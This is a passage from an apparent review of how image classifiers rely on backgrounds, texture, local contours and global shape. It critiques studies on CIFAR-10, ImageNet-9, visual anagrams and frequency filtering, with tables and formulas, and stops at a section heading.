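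These figures are a lower bound on how much the backgrounds reveal about the class. The whole background includes its colour, so the best possible classifier given the whole background would do at least as well as the best one given only the colour's name, and could do much better. "Blue" covers both an even sky and a sea with a horizon above it, and that difference might separate many of the airplanes from the ships. A single word also leaves out the shade, the layout and every secondary colour. The person who chose the colour labels saw the objects too, so the labels can carry some information about the objects. For example, an image can be labelled "others" because its object is large, but that category is too small for this to change the totals much.

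### Whether networks use the colour

Chiu and colleagues go further and claim that networks rely on these colours. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compared its accuracy across the colour groups of each class. Accuracy varied between groups and fell sharply for some groups of airplanes, birds and deer. They argue that it would be fairly consistent if background colour played no part.

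To express the unevenness as one number, they start with the spread within each class,

$$\sigma_w^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - \bar{s})^2}{\sum_i w_i - 1}$$

where $s_i$ is the accuracy on colour group $i$, $w_i$ is the number of images in it, and $\bar{s}$ is the accuracy on the whole class. Averaging $\sigma_w^2$ over the ten classes and taking the square root gives a measure that they call MacroStd. The ResNet-18 scored 2.24 percentage points.

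That number means little without knowing what a network that ignored colour would score. Such a network would still make its mistakes somewhere, and by luck some colours would get more of them. Suppose the true accuracy is $p$ for every colour. The measured accuracy of a group of $w_i$ images then varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/w_i$, so each group adds roughly $p(1-p)$ to the sum in the formula. Eight groups around a shared average have seven degrees of freedom, and each class has 1,000 images, so the expected value is

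$$\sigma_w^2 \approx \frac{7\,p(1-p)}{999} = \frac{7 \times 0.9516 \times 0.0484}{999} \approx 0.00032$$

whose square root is 1.8 percentage points. This too is arithmetic and not a result from the paper. Most of the 2.24 points is therefore what chance alone would produce. Subtracting the variances leaves a real spread of about 1.3 points. By a rough calculation, an excess of this size is unlikely to be luck, so accuracy probably does vary with background colour, but only a little.

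The worst-group figures that Chiu and colleagues emphasise depend even more on chance. Only 4 airplanes and 2 trucks have a red background. A network that is right 95% of the time, whatever the background colour, has a 19% chance of misclassifying at least one of the 4 airplanes, which would put its accuracy on that group at 75% or lower. Selecting the worst of eight groups in every class makes it likely that the figures include some chance errors of this kind.

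Chance also explains part of their evidence that the measure works. They report a correlation of −0.89 between MacroStd and accuracy across training methods. But $p(1-p)$ shrinks as accuracy rises towards 100%, so more accurate networks would have a lower MacroStd even if colour did not affect any of them. Their training method, FlowAug, uses a generative network to vary the overall look of each training image. A network trained with one version of FlowAug had an accuracy of 96.22% and a MacroStd of 1.65. The noise formula gives 1.6 for that accuracy, so the test detects hardly any dependence on background colour in this network's mistakes.

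Even the real part of the spread has more than one possible cause. A network that had learned to expect deer on green would make more mistakes on the 8 deer with a white background. So would a network that ignored the background, if those 8 deer happened to be small, partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. As with parked airplanes, unusual surroundings and unusual views may well go together. Moving the same deer from a white background to a green one could separate these explanations, which sorting images by background can't do.

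Schaumlöffel and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the study as finding that networks reach high CIFAR-10 accuracy by relying solely on background colours. Chiu and colleagues did not test any network on background colour alone, and by their counts no classifier could get more than 23% of those test images right from the colour categories they recorded. The ResNet-18's other 72 percentage points of accuracy must come from the object or some richer property of the background.

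Schaumlöffel and colleagues looked at maps of the image regions that simple classifiers respond to. They observed that grass or sky is often enough to classify a car or an airplane when there are only ten classes, while choosing among 1,000 classes requires wheels and wings. The photographs came from STL10, whose images are larger than CIFAR-10's. The observation is plausible, but it does not fit well with the ImageNet-9 experiment, in which having sixteen times as many classes barely changed how much classifiers used backgrounds.

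Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained several networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training images, and averaged their predictions. They then looked for CIFAR-10 test images on which the networks agreed on a wrong answer. These included a small cluster of airplanes on the sea, whose backgrounds resemble those of the ship class. A mistake that every network makes is probably caused by something in the training images rather than by chance in one training run.

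Şimşek and colleagues distinguish links of this kind, where a background suggests one particular wrong class, from weaker links to several classes. Their example of a weak link is a white background, which they associate with cars, ships, birds and deer. The colour counts fit this well for automobiles, which have 130 white backgrounds, but poorly for deer, which have 8. The airplanes on the sea are hand-picked illustrations, and an airplane floating low in the water may itself look like a boat at 32 by 32 pixels. These illustrations make it likely that backgrounds sometimes mislead CIFAR-10 networks, but they don't show how often.

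### A background shortcut at 32 by 32 pixels

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology show that a 32 by 32 background is detailed enough for a network to learn from. Both paste handwritten digits (0 to 9) from the standard MNIST dataset onto CIFAR-10 photographs, which serve only as backgrounds. The network has to name the digit.

In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed black digits on photographs, with each digit having its own fixed set of $N$ photographs. With $N = 1$, every 3 in the training set might be on the same picture of a frog, and every 7 on the same picture of a truck. A network can then classify the digit from the photograph alone. For the test, Hidayat reassigned the same photographs to different digits, so that the 3s might appear on the truck, and also recorded how often the network predicted the digit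 originally paired with the photograph.

With few photographs per digit, the networks predicted the photograph's old digit almost every time. The main tests used LeNet, a small network with about 62,000 adjustable weights. It classified 37.5% of the reassigned images correctly with 4 photographs per digit, 71.3% with 8 and more than 91% with 32. When Hidayat trained the same network on digits without backgrounds, it reached about 94%, so the digits were legible throughout. The network relied on the photographs instead because they were an easier way to get the same answer.

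Larger networks relied on the shortcut for longer. With 8 photographs per digit, two residual networks of about 175,000 and 369,000 weights classified only 13.0% and 26.6% of the reassigned images correctly. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more photographs before it becomes easier to learn the digits. He is cautious about the comparison because he used only one training recipe and excluded some runs of the larger networks that had failed to learn the task. LeNet reached its 71.3% accuracy when trained to minimise squared error, and its accuracy in the same setting was 33 points lower with cross-entropy, the more usual objective for classifiers.

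Nouwens (2026), in *Masking your problems away*, ran a similar experiment but tested on background photographs that were not in the training set. With one photograph per digit, accuracy was near 100% on the training photographs and 15% on new ones, barely above chance. The gap had almost closed at 64 photographs per digit. At 32, a network trained on black or white digits reached about 80% on new photographs, while one trained on magenta digits did nearly as well on new photographs as on the training ones. Magenta is rare in CIFAR-10 photographs, so the digits stood out. A network seems to rely less on a background that correlates with the label when the object is easier to pick out.

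Low resolution thus does not prevent a network from using a background shortcut. It is less clear how far this result applies to ordinary CIFAR-10 training, because the background predicts the label perfectly in these experiments, while the colour of a real CIFAR-10 background predicts the class 23% of the time. The networks also had to memorise at most 640 particular photographs, whereas a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, each with its own background. If those backgrounds were as unrelated as the photographs that Hidayat assigned to each digit, one would expect the shortcut to fade long before 5,000. But hundreds of airplanes share much the same blue sky, so a network can learn "blue sky" once and use it for all of them.

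### Why 23% and 40 to 50% are not comparable

The 23% from CIFAR-10 and the 40 to 50% from ImageNet-9 both measure available information, and their chance rates are close, at 10% and 11%. Almost everything else differs, so the figures don't show that the background gives away about half as much in small images.

The CIFAR-10 figure comes from a lookup table whose only input is one of eight words. The ImageNet-9 figure comes from networks that learned from thousands of background pixels and could use a horizon, a flower or a fishing net. A similar lookup table for ImageNet-9, built from labels of its background colours, would probably also score well below 40%. The ImageNet-9 images also reveal the size of the missing object's box, which on its own was enough for about 23% accuracy, coincidentally the same as the CIFAR-10 figure.

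The classes also differ. ImageNet-9 puts all its wheeled vehicles into one class, so a road indicates the correct class. In CIFAR-10, a classifier that sees a road must still choose between automobile and truck. But ImageNet-9 has separate classes for dogs, other carnivores and primates, whose backgrounds share a lot of greenery. It is hard to say which task is easier for a classifier that sees only backgrounds.

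A fair comparison needs experiments that none of these studies report. Chiu and colleagues did not train on CIFAR-10 images with the objects covered, or swap backgrounds between images. Xiao and colleagues did not shrink ImageNet-9 to 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking it would be the cleanest test of resolution, because only the number of pixels would change, not the photographs or classes. If networks trained on the shrunken backgrounds still reached 40% or more, resolution could not be the reason backgrounds matter less in CIFAR-10.

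## Whether networks use the whole outline or pieces of it

A network can depend on an object's contours without representing its whole outline. It may respond to wheels or ears wherever they appear and add up the evidence, much as a bag-of-local-features network does. Such a network uses the shapes of the parts but ignores their arrangement, so it would classify a car the same way if the wheels were on the roof.

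A mug and a bucket show what this kind of network would miss. Both can consist of an open cylinder and a curved handle, but the mug's handle is on the side and the bucket's arches over the top. Suppose a network scores each class by counting parts:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, n_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of times part $k$ appears in the image, and $w_{ck}$ and $b_c$ are again a learned weight and a constant. Both objects have one cylinder and one handle, so every class gets the same score for the mug as for the bucket, whatever the weights. To tell them apart, a network needs a filter that responds to a combination, such as a handle beside a cylinder, and that covers a patch large enough to include both. Deep networks have filters that cover large enough patches. To find out whether training puts them to this use, experimenters can rearrange an object's parts while keeping the parts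 themselves.

### Shapes without their usual surface

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape and can predict how people judge shape. Their networks recognised about 40% of solid silhouettes, compared with 80% to 90% of coloured drawings.

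In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues objected that earlier tests had not separated local contours from the global outline. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on pictures that keep an object's shape but change or remove its surface. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and chose among its 1,000 classes. The table shows how often VGG-19, the better of the two, named the object whose shape was in the picture.

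| Pictures | Number | Right first choice | Right class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Line outlines | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 |

People recognise all of these objects easily. But the outlines are a doubtful test of what networks do with photographs, because VGG-19 may have treated the thin black line itself as the object. Its wrong answers included "hook" and "safety pin".

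The black silhouettes contain no information except their contours and colour, so VGG-19 must have got some information from the contours. But it did not rely on the outline alone. When Baker and colleagues kept the outlines identical but made the figures white on black, the number of silhouettes with the right class in the top five fell from 20 to 7. With red figures on white, the number was 9.

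VGG-19 gave the texture class a higher probability than the shape class for 23 of the 40 textured silhouettes and a lower one for the other 17, a difference that could easily be chance. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, describes the networks as having classified by texture when the two cues conflicted, which is a stronger claim than these counts support. The results differed more clearly by kind of object, with the shape class getting the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

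Baker and colleagues suggest that manufactured objects often have a distinctive piece, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals have similar local contours and differ more in their proportions. If so, a network that used only pieces of contour would do better on manufactured objects. The mistakes also suggest that networks use pieces of contour. When a bear's silhouette was simplified into mostly straight segments, people still saw a bear, but VGG-19 answered "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which all have straight edges.

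### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

To test the idea directly, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global outline but kept most of the local edges. In another they kept the global outline but made its entire edge sawtoothed, which disrupted the local contour.

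VGG-19 had the right class in its top five for five of the six rearranged objects and for none of the jagged ones. By contrast, ten people who saw each picture for one second named 23.3% of the rearranged objects, and ten others named 91.7% of the jagged ones.

VGG-19 evidently depended more on pieces of contour than on their arrangement. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have no access to global shape at all, but six pictures are too few to establish that. Rearranging the parts reduced the average probability of the right class to less than half, a drop that top-five scoring doesn't show. Some of that drop could come from the new arrangement, and some from edges damaged where the pieces met.

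The sawtooth edge also added misleading information. VGG-19 often output "poodle" or "curly-coated retriever", presumably because the teeth resembled curly fur. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a network has to pick one of its classes, while people wrote down whatever they saw and remarked that a rearranged camel was not really a camel.

### Circles made of corners

In a follow-up, *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues used figures simple enough to control completely. They retrained AlexNet on outlines of circles and squares of many sizes until it misclassified fewer than 2% of new ones. They then showed it eight figures, squares made of half-circles and circles made of right-angled corners, in which the pieces conflicted with the whole.

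AlexNet's classification matched the overall figure in only two of the eight cases, both circles with very small corners. It classified every square made of curves as a circle. VGG-19 produced the same classifications. A ResNet-50 trained on both Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary photographs classified nearly everything as a circle, even a rectangle with extra corners attached to its sides. Training against texture had not made it classify reliably by the overall figure.

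A network can learn the first task from corners and curves alone. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues built new training circles and squares from straight edges, squiggles, clouds and stars, so that the pieces no longer predicted the label. AlexNet's answers then matched the overall figure in six of the eight test cases, and VGG-19's in four. Retraining only AlexNet's last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, so the useful features must already have been present after ordinary ImageNet training. The new task only gave them more weight.

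These features could still have been something other than the arrangement of the pieces. Baker and colleagues tested the retrained AlexNet on further figures and concluded that it was still insensitive to how the pieces fitted together, so the training had changed its answers without giving it a human concept of a circle.

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) returned to recognisable objects, using animal silhouettes. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, describes the set as 40 silhouettes for each of nine ImageNet classes. For the "Frankenstein" version, Baker and Elder cut each animal across the middle, mirrored one half and rejoined the halves. A bear's head might then sit above its hind legs, but the animal remains a single object without jagged edges. People did much worse on these pictures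 than on the originals, while networks did about equally well on both. More brain-like training and architectures did not remove this difference between people and networks.

The cut has little effect on a symmetrical silhouette, such as a turtle seen from above. A silhouette also lacks the surface detail of a photograph, so the test may miss some sensitivity to arrangement.

### The same patches in two arrangements

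*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports a test that avoids both limitations. The two pictures in each pair use the same 16 square patches, arranged differently in a 4 by 4 grid. For example, one arrangement forms a wolf and the other an elephant.

The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At every step, the model estimated how to make the current picture more like a wolf, and how to make the same picture with its patches rearranged more like an elephant. The researchers put the second estimate back into the original order and combined it with the first. After many steps, the same patches formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The researchers produced 72 pairs from nine animal categories.

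They call the result the Configural Shape Score:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their labels, and the bracket counts as 1 only if the network $f$ gets both right. A network that ignored the arrangement of the patches would give both pictures the same answer. It might name the wolf correctly every time and reach 50% accuracy on single pictures, but its configural score would be zero. Random guessing among nine categories gives 1/81, or 1.2%.

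The researchers tested 86 networks. Several of the best were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide a picture into small patches and repeatedly update the description of each patch using information from the others. The table shows some of the scores, with the number of pairs calculated from the percentages.

| Network | Learned from | Configural score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% | 4 |
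| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.67% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.78% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 77.78% | 56 |

The best networks came close to human scores. BagNet-33 provides a check on the test because its 33-pixel view spans the seams between neighbouring patches. Its low score means that the pattern at the seams is not enough to identify the animals.

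ResNet-50 did poorly, but its 12 pairs are far more than the one expected from guessing. This counts against the claim that conventional convolutional networks have no access to arrangement. They seem to have some, but too little to decide most cases.

The networks' internal responses support this reading. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same patches produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal made of different patches, right through to the last layer. The same was true in the early layers of EVA-CLIP, but in later layers the pictures of the same animal produced the more similar responses.

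### Blocking information from distant patches

The transformer DINOv2-B/14 divides a 224 by 224 pixel picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which exchange information through attention. The researchers restricted this exchange in a single processing block so that each patch could draw only on patches at most one or two steps away. The configural score dropped sharply when the block was in the middle of the network, and much less when it was near the beginning or end. When they allowed only more distant patches instead, the score barely changed.

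The supervised ViT-B/16 was less sensitive to losing its distant patches. Its score had less room to fall, but the overall summary it uses for classification also changed less. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from the same group, adds that high-scoring networks keep information about position into their deeper layers. Removing the influence of surrounding patches in the middle blocks made the score collapse.

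These experiments show that the high scores depend on combining separate parts of the picture, but not that the network uses a complete silhouette. Two steps cover only 28 pixels, an eighth of the picture's width, so much of what counts as "distant" is still fairly close. A network might recognise an elephant from the position of the trunk relative to one ear without using the outline of its back.

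### A higher shape bias from the same network

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that stylized training, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest filter responses all increased shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the configural score. This suggests that shape bias does not measure sensitivity to arrangement. Across all the networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

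The researchers also repeated the cue-conflict test with the conflicting texture removed from the background but left on the object. Shape bias, adjusted here for how well each network recognised shape, rose consistently across the 86 networks. Removing the background texture raised it in ordinary networks about as much as stylized training had on the original images. The networks themselves had not changed, so they cannot have become better at using shape.

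This extends the result of Wolff and Wolff, who removed the background texture for a single ResNet-50, to a wide range of networks. It also casts doubt on what stylized training achieves. In attribution maps for a stylized ResNet-50, the evidence often came from small, texture-rich fragments of the object.

The configural score also predicted reliance on the background better than shape bias did. It had a correlation of 0.76 with an ImageNet-9 measure of how much a network relies on the object instead of its surroundings, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. The higher correlation does not show that sensitivity to arrangement makes a network ignore the background, because stronger networks tend to do well on many tests.

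### Architecture, data and training objective

The high scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are strong evidence against extending Baker and colleagues' conclusions about AlexNet and VGG-19 to neural networks in general. The cause of the improvement is less clear.

A transformer architecture does not guarantee sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy (76.35% and 74.96%), yet their configural scores differ by 54 points. Convolutional networks can also be sensitive to arrangement. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024) changed the distances between facial features in some pictures and replaced the eyes or mouth in others. In two convolutional networks trained to identify faces, changing the distances altered the internal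 responses more than replacing the features did. All faces have the same parts, so their spacing is useful for telling people apart. However, the spacing of features within a face is a narrower property than the silhouette of an animal.

The amount of training data may affect whether networks use the whole outline. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports tests of more than 1,000 models on objects with fragmented contours. Most of the models failed. People recognise such objects better when the fragments follow the direction of the contour than when they have no direction, and models trained on larger datasets showed more of this preference. But these models are often also larger and trained with different methods, so the trend alone does not isolate the effect of data.

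The other main candidate explanation is the training objective. DINOv2 is trained to produce consistent descriptions of different views of an image, and SigLIP is trained to match images to captions. Either task could reward describing the whole object more than classification does. But SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16 were trained on different images, so their 54-point difference combines the effects of data and objective. Separating these effects would require training the same transformer on the same images with each objective.

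Networks trained on web images may also do better partly because of the test pictures' style. The researchers asked the diffusion model for paintings, which are common on the web but rare in ImageNet. Measuring each network's accuracy on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals would show how much of the gap comes from style.

### What "shape" can mean in the debate

The anagram test does not distinguish between reliance on texture and reliance on local shape. Fur and ears both remain intact when the patches move, so a network that recognised animals by either one, regardless of position, would fail. ResNet-50's low score is therefore compatible with both the texture hypothesis and Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that networks rely on local shape.

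There is good evidence that contours affect how conventional networks trained on ImageNet classify images, but little evidence that the complete outline does. The shuffling results of Burgert and colleagues are consistent with this. These networks can be called "shape-based" only if shape includes local parts, such as an ear or a wheel.

The best self-supervised and caption-trained transformers can clearly use the arrangement of parts when nothing else distinguishes two pictures, but in an ordinary photograph the parts alone may be enough. CLIP, which also learned from captions, lost little accuracy under the coarse shuffle, so even a caption-trained network can usually name a common object without the whole outline.

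## What counts as texture or outline at 32 by 32 pixels

Nearly all the experiments on shape and texture used images of about 224 by 224 pixels. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, a cat's ear may be two pixels wide and its fur has no visible strands, so "texture" and "outline" don't mean quite the same things as in a large photograph.

### Which patterns survive

A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat, so an image 32 pixels wide can show at most 16 repeats across its width, while one 224 pixels wide can show 112. Shrinking the larger image to the smaller size removes any pattern with between 16 and 112 repeats.

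The table shows what this does to an invented tabby cat.

| Feature | At 224 × 224 | At 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between tufts of fur | 4 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| Width of an ear | 14 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Distance between stripes | 21 pixels | 3 pixels |
| Width of the head | 45 pixels | 6.4 pixels |
| Length of the cat | 140 pixels | 20 pixels |

The tufts blend into an even tone, as would the fine structure of a bird's feathers. The stripes are coarse enough to survive, as are the patches on a piebald horse. An animal's surface therefore keeps mostly its colour and coarse markings. Some roughness may also remain, because fur is uneven, and a frog's mottled back can still vary more from pixel to pixel than an airplane's painted side. A network could use that roughness, but it is a much weaker clue than visible fur.

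The outline also loses detail, but it takes up a larger share of the object. Suppose the cat fills a rectangle of 140 by 70 pixels in the large photograph. Of its 9,800 pixels, 416 lie along the edge, or 4%. In the small photograph the rectangle measures 20 by 10 pixels, and 56 of its 200 pixels lie along the edge, or 28%. A network therefore has much less surface away from the edge to learn from. The edge is also less distinct, because many of those 56 pixels mix cat with sofa.

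The ResNet-50 that Wolff and Wolff tested also relied less on texture as the masked objects shrank. However, they changed only the test images, so their result does not show what a network learns when all its training images are tiny.

Sawada and colleagues propose measuring how much texture a dataset contains by smoothing away fine variation in brightness, keeping the strong edges, and calculating how similar the result is to the original. A score of 1 means that smoothing changed nothing. Sketches score 0.999 and photographs of dogs 0.699. The score also predicted which kind of network would do well. A network built to favour shape was 3.1 points more accurate than a standard one on the sketches and 26.5 points less accurate on the dogs. CIFAR-10 was not among their six datasets. Scoring the same dog photographs before and after shrinking would directly estimate how much texture is lost.

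### Small patches that contain whole parts

The largest BagNet uses 33-pixel patches, which correspond to only about 4.7 pixels in CIFAR-10. Conversely, a 6-pixel patch in CIFAR-10 covers as much of the scene as a 42-pixel patch in a 224 by 224 image. That is nearly enough for the whole head of the invented cat, whereas a 6-pixel patch of the large photograph would contain only a bit of fur.

A 6-pixel patch of a CIFAR-10 image can contain an ear, a wheel or the tip of a wing against the sky, but it has room for at most three repeats of any pattern, which is barely a texture. A network limited to such patches might therefore use local shape and hardly any texture. In large photographs, it is easier to equate local cues with texture, because a small patch often contains only surface.

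Sawada and colleagues' description of texture bias as favouring local patterns over global shapes is misleading at low resolution. By that description, a CIFAR-10 network that recognised cats by their heads would count as texture-biased, even though the images show almost no fur.

### Classifying CIFAR-10 from patches

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) built a CIFAR-10 classifier from 6 by 6 patches. They cut patches at random from the training images to form a dictionary, then slid a 6 by 6 window across each image and compared its contents with the dictionary at each of the 729 positions. At each position, they assigned a 1 to the closest 40% of the dictionary patches and a 0 to the rest. They added these values up over small regions to get a rough map of which patterns occurred where. A linear classifier,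 the only part that learned from the labels, converted the map into class scores.

The approach goes back to Coates and colleagues in 2011, and Recht and colleagues extended it in 2019 to a much larger dictionary. The table gives the accuracies that Thiry and colleagues list for classifiers with 6 by 6 patches.

| Classifier | Patches in dictionary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coates and colleagues | 1,000 | 68.6% |
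| Recht and colleagues | 200,000 | 85.6% |
| Thiry and colleagues | 10,000 | 85.6% |
| Thiry and colleagues | 60,000 | 86.7% |
| Thiry and colleagues, graded matches | 60,000 | 86.9% |

With one extra layer before the class scores, Thiry and colleagues reached 88.5% accuracy, close to the 89.1% they cite for AlexNet. A smaller version with 2,048 patches reached 82.5%, and changing its patch width between 4 and 8 pixels made little difference.

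Taking the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered the smaller version's accuracy by only 0.4 points. The patches seem to work as general detectors of edges, spots and colours rather than as stored pictures of particular ears or wheels. Even patches of random noise gave 78.6% accuracy, about 8 points less than real ones.

These accuracies are high, but they don't show that outlines are unnecessary, because the classifier also uses rough position. Leaving out some averaging over small shifts, its score for class $c$ is

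$$s_c = b_c + \sum_d \sum_j w_{cdj}\,\Phi_{dj}$$

where $\Phi_{dj}$ counts the matches to dictionary patch $d$ in region $j$, and $w_{cdj}$ is a learned weight. The weight depends on $j$, so a horizontal edge can count towards "airplane" in the middle of the image and towards "ship" lower down. From the settings that Thiry and colleagues give, the regions scored together span about 25 of the image's 32 pixels. That is wide enough for the weights to form a crude template of a whole object.

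The linear classifier still can't check that the parts of an object occur together. A wing-like edge adds the same amount to the airplane score whether or not a fuselage is beside it. Fairly good accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore does not require representing the outline as a single shape. One could measure how much the rough layout contributes by giving each feature the same weight in every region, as a BagNet does, and seeing how much accuracy drops.

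Standard networks reach about 95%. Some of the 8-point gap could come from sensitivity to how parts are arranged, but it could also come from better detectors for the parts themselves. The patches also come from the whole image, including the background. Like BagNet accuracy, these results measure what information is available, and a standard CIFAR-10 network may reach its decisions differently.

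### Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10

Fourier analysis breaks an image into waves. Low-frequency waves, which have few cycles across the image, carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used this to make two altered versions of CIFAR-10. In the low-pass version, they deleted every wave with more than 11 cycles across the image, which removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 3 pixels. In the other, they deleted the same randomly chosen tenth of the waves from every image. The objects are still easy to recognise in the examples they print.

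They trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested each network on all the versions. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified.

| Training images | Original test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% |
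| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% |

Removing the fine detail lowered the ordinarily trained network's accuracy by 18 points. A network trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 images misclassified only 7.07% of them. The fine detail adds less than 2 points to the accuracy that a network can reach, so the ordinary network depended on it far more than the task required.

Part of the 18-point loss may come from flaws that the filter adds. Cutting off frequencies abruptly leaves faint ripples near edges, and Jo and Bengio acknowledge that their filters produce visible flaws, often in the background. The deleted frequencies also help make edges sharp, so the loss does not show that the network used texture instead of contours. Jo and Bengio conclude only that networks tend to learn superficial regularities of their training images. Making the network deeper barely helped, and one with 92 layers still misclassified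 25.75% of the low-pass images. Training on all three versions removed most of the problem, but they doubt that it taught the network anything more abstract.

The same caution applies to Jiang and colleagues' blur tests on large photographs. Their Semantic Degradation Index adjusts for how much category information each change removes, but not for how unfamiliar the altered image is to the network. Retraining on the altered images, as Jo and Bengio did, helps separate the two effects.

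### Broad patterns are not necessarily shapes

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to equate high frequencies with texture and low frequencies with shape. It compares CIFAR-10 with datasets in which texture defines the classes, such as tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces.

They sorted the waves into groups from low to high frequency, deleted one group at a time from the test images, and measured how much accuracy a trained ResNet-50 lost. In CIFAR-10, the lowest 22 groups contributed roughly equally. These groups extend to about 11 cycles across the image, the same limit that Jo and Bengio used. In the texture datasets, a few of the very lowest groups contributed most of the accuracy, which means that networks trained to recognise fine patterns were relying on broad shading.

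In those datasets, the network used broad shading as a shortcut. When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies and retrained the network, accuracy rose by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10 it rose by only 0.6 points, little more than the variation between training runs.

Şirin and colleagues assume that CIFAR-10 is "shape-driven" because its classes are objects. Their experiments don't separate outlines from other patterns of up to 11 cycles, such as a horse's patches, a horizon or the contrast between a white airplane and a blue sky. They also say their results agree with Jo and Bengio's, but they give the CIFAR-10 cut-off as 4.25 cycles, which Jo and Bengio used for photographs of house numbers. The correct cut-off is 11 cycles, so the low-pass images kept most of the waves that contribute to accuracy. This makes it harder to attribute the ordinary network's 18-point loss to missing information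 alone.

Networks relied more on this shortcut at lower resolution. For ground surfaces, the lowest-frequency group's contribution to accuracy rose from 28% at 224 by 224 pixels to 41% at 112 and 47% at 56. For tissue slides, it rose from 24% to 33% and then 35%. Şirin and colleagues explain that shrinking an image concentrates its information in the lower frequencies. If the same held for photographs of objects, small images would make networks rely more on broad tones, including those of the background. However, neither dataset shows objects against a scene, and even the smallest images were much larger than CIFAR-10's.

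### Shortcuts made of texture or shape

*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) looked for frequencies that networks use as shortcuts for particular classes. Several of its ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, Siamese cat, tailed frog and container ship, are close to classes in CIFAR-10.

For each class, researchers deleted one frequency at a time and ranked the frequencies by how much the network's performance dropped. They then filtered every test image to keep only the top 5% for that class. If the network still classifies zebra pictures as zebras, those frequencies are enough to identify a zebra. If it also classifies pictures of other classes as zebras, it is treating those frequencies as a sign of zebras whatever the picture contains.

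On images filtered to the zebra frequencies, a ResNet-18 recognised 80% of the zebras and labelled 11.8% of the other images zebras, up from 0.2% on unfiltered images. It also gave a photograph of a person in zebra-print clothes a 99.84% probability of being a zebra. After training on stylized images, the zebra shortcut almost disappeared, but a shortcut for Siamese cats appeared. On images filtered to the Siamese cat frequencies, the network recognised 98% of the cats and labelled 55% of the other images Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues describe the zebra shortcut as texture-based and the cat shortcut as shape-based.

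The labels rest partly on how the filtered pictures look, and a set of frequencies doesn't correspond neatly to either texture or shape. Still, the cat result suggests that relying on shape can also be a shortcut, since a network can label any vaguely cat-like arrangement of light and dark as a Siamese cat without having learned what a cat looks like.

Wang and colleagues also made artificial datasets of 32 by 32 pixel images, each with four classes that differed in their frequencies. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from only a single band. ResNet-18 learned that class first, even when the band was the highest of the four. Networks therefore don't always learn the broadest patterns first, and at CIFAR-10's size they can readily learn fine patterns that separate the classes well. But most of the detail in real fur and feathers is too fine to fit within the 16-cycle limit,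 so no network can learn it from images this small.

### Whether removing detail leads to a preference for shape

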